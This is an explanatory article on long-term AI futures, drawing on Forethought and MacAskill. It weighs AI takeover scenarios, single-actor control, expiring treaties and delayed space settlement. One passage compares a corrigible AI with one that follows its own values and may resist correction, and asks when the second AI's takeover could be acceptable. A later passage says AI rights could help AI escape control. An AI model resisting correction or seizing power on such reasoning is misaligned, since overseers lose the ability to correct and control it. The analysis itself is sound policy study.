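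MacAskill expects about two-thirds of the total variance to remain in 2100. He expects most of the reduction before then to come from causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity, such as a permanent world government or the division of space. On his figures, extinction and disempowerment would account for less than a sixth of the total variance. He presents these estimates as his own view and shows no calculation.

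### Which factors affect the most endings?

A factor can be important because it affects several steps in the tree, so the table ranks six factors by how many steps each directly affects. The order of tied factors is a judgement. "Either way" means that a change in the factor could make the result more or less likely, and a dash means that the factor has little direct effect. The last column assumes that no single actor gains control.

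| Change | Humanity survives | One actor gains control | That actor stays at home | Power keeps shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI more reliably does what its makers intend | More likely | Either way | Either way | Less likely |
| The leader's advantage grows | Either way | More likely | – | Either way |
| Agreements become easier to verify | More likely | Less likely | – | Less likely |
| Defence becomes stronger | More likely | Less likely | – | Less likely |
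| The winner wants more resources | Less likely | – | Less likely | – |
| Space becomes accessible sooner | – | Either way | – | Either way |

The first factor to consider is whether AI does what its makers intend, because this affects every step. Such AI would be less likely to take over and kill people, and rivals could trust it to enforce a treaty. But it could also make a coup easier. Whether it would make expansion more likely depends on what its makers want.

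A larger lead makes a single winner more likely, but its effect on survival is less clear. A leader that is years ahead can stop to test its AI, while one that is weeks ahead may feel unable to. But a rival that expects to fall permanently behind might start a war. AI developers' current leads are short, so they have little time to pause unless their competitors pause too.

Forethought argues that the United States and China would both want to slow an AI boom that threatened to upset the existing order. But each may still race if it fears the other will cheat. Verification could solve this problem for factories, chips and power stations, which are hard to hide. Software improvements would be much harder to verify, and they might be enough to make AI far more capable. If the two countries could verify a deal, each might prefer a guaranteed share of the benefits to a gamble on winning everything.

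The balance between attack and defence affects as many steps as verification does, but it may differ from place to place. Defenders could have the advantage between galaxies even if a few people on Earth could kill billions with an engineered disease. Stronger defences between the stars would help only if civilisation survived long enough to reach other stars.

The winner's goals matter mainly after it has won. The more resources an AI wants, the less likely it is to let sunlight reach Earth or to stay near the Sun. Developers might try to build what Forethought calls modest AI, which would gain little from taking over the world because it is averse to risk or soon has all it wants. A modest AI would be less likely to seize power, and if it did, it would be more likely than other AIs to leave the galaxy unused.

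Early access to space could help a leader make its advantage permanent, or it could let several powers spread out before any one of them could control the rest. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is when large-scale industry in space becomes possible.

### Preventing one bad ending can cause another

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which preventing extinction makes the future worse on average. In the example, small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone, and there is a 1% chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk. But it would reduce cultural diversity and control its citizens more tightly, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts.

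Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid one. If *b* stands for carrying on as before and *x* for creating the government, the change in expected value is:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first term is the benefit of a safer world, and the second is the change in how good the surviving world would be. If the future is worth 1 without the government, the government would change its expected value by 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Someone who wanted only to avoid catastrophe would choose the government, even though it would lower the expected value by 4%.

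The result depends on how long the danger lasts. If the 1% risk returned every century and nothing else could remove it, the chance of surviving without the government would fall below 95% after six centuries, and the government could then be the better choice. But if people could develop good defences within a century, choosing the government would mean accepting a permanent loss to avoid a danger that would have lasted a century at most.

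Strengthening the leading AI developer involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a larger lead gives it time to make its AI safe, raising the chance of survival in the invented tree from 80% to 90%. Suppose the lead also raises the chance that one actor gains lasting control, if humanity survives, from 50% to 70%. The chance of extinction then falls from 20% to 10%, and that of continuing flux from 12% to about 8%. But the chance that humanity survives under a single ruler rises from 40% to 63%, so the change is much less attractive if that ruler is likely to be a tyrant.

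Developers also have to choose how far an AI should follow its own moral judgement. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI with good values of its own might resist correction more often, but it might leave people a free society on Earth if it took over. Suppose a corrigible AI has a 10% chance of taking over and would create a worthless future if it did, while an AI with its own values has a 15% chance of taking over. The second is better only if the future after its takeover would be worth more than a third as much as a future under human control.

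Legal rights for AI systems, such as the right to earn money and own property, could reduce the risk of takeover by giving them a peaceful way to get what they want. But Forethought warns that granting too many rights too early could make it easier for AI to escape human control. Since digital minds could multiply much faster than people, equal voting rights could soon give them almost all political power.

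### Spreading power and buying time

Governments could try to gain the time that a large lead provides without putting one person in charge. Forethought suggests three arrangements: one country could lead while power stayed divided among its companies and institutions, an alliance of democracies could share the lead, or all countries could build advanced AI together. To make a coup harder, a government could buy military AI from several suppliers and require it to refuse illegal orders. AI companies should also limit access to their most powerful systems, even for senior executives.

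Countries outside the United States could strengthen their position by building data centres and factories for advanced chips. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already control important parts of the supply chain, which could give them a say in how others use advanced AI. Forethought recognises that these measures could also intensify an arms race.

A government with a secure lead could slow development by requiring safety tests and human approval for important steps. It could also stop companies from pooling their chips once AI starts speeding up its own development. Forethought estimates that pooling would quickly give the largest training runs about three times as much computing power. Later, countries might agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year.

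### Commitments that expire

A temporary agreement could reduce an immediate danger without determining the whole future. In the terrorism example, a world government that ended after a century would avoid the 1% extinction risk and most of the 5% loss from a permanent government. But its leaders might refuse to give up power. Ignoring any harm during the first century, the temporary government would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent were below 20%, because at 20% the expected loss (20% × 5%) would equal the 1% risk it removes.

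Forethought proposes that major new laws and institutions end after a fixed period unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

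Even a 20-year agreement could last too long if AI sped up economic growth. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a million times larger by the time the agreement expired. Forethought suggests that an agreement could instead end after computers had performed a certain number of calculations. The members could still disagree about renewal, and whoever had gained the most power might ignore the deadline. Spreading control of the armed forces among several members would make the deadline harder to ignore.

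### Delaying the settlement of space

Countries could also postpone claims to other star systems until they had agreed on how to divide them. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. A milder rule could allow scientific missions but require international approval before anyone claimed resources. The restrictions might begin only when AI started to cause extremely rapid progress, or when the space economy reached 1% of Earth's.

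Forethought thinks countries probably won't agree to wait, in which case the rule would be first come, first served. Leaders may realise that large-scale settlement is close only a few years before the first launches, so Forethought recommends discussing the rules well before then. Space lawyers could start small, for example by adding a clause to new treaties that makes claims outside the solar system depend on international agreement.

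A temporary ban on launches reduces the danger that one power will claim everything before its rivals can respond. But an organisation able to stop every launch could also make the ban permanent. A fixed end date would help only if the organisation could not extend the ban on its own. Several countries could keep their own launchers under international inspection, so that any of them could resume expansion when the ban ended, but more countries could then break the ban early.
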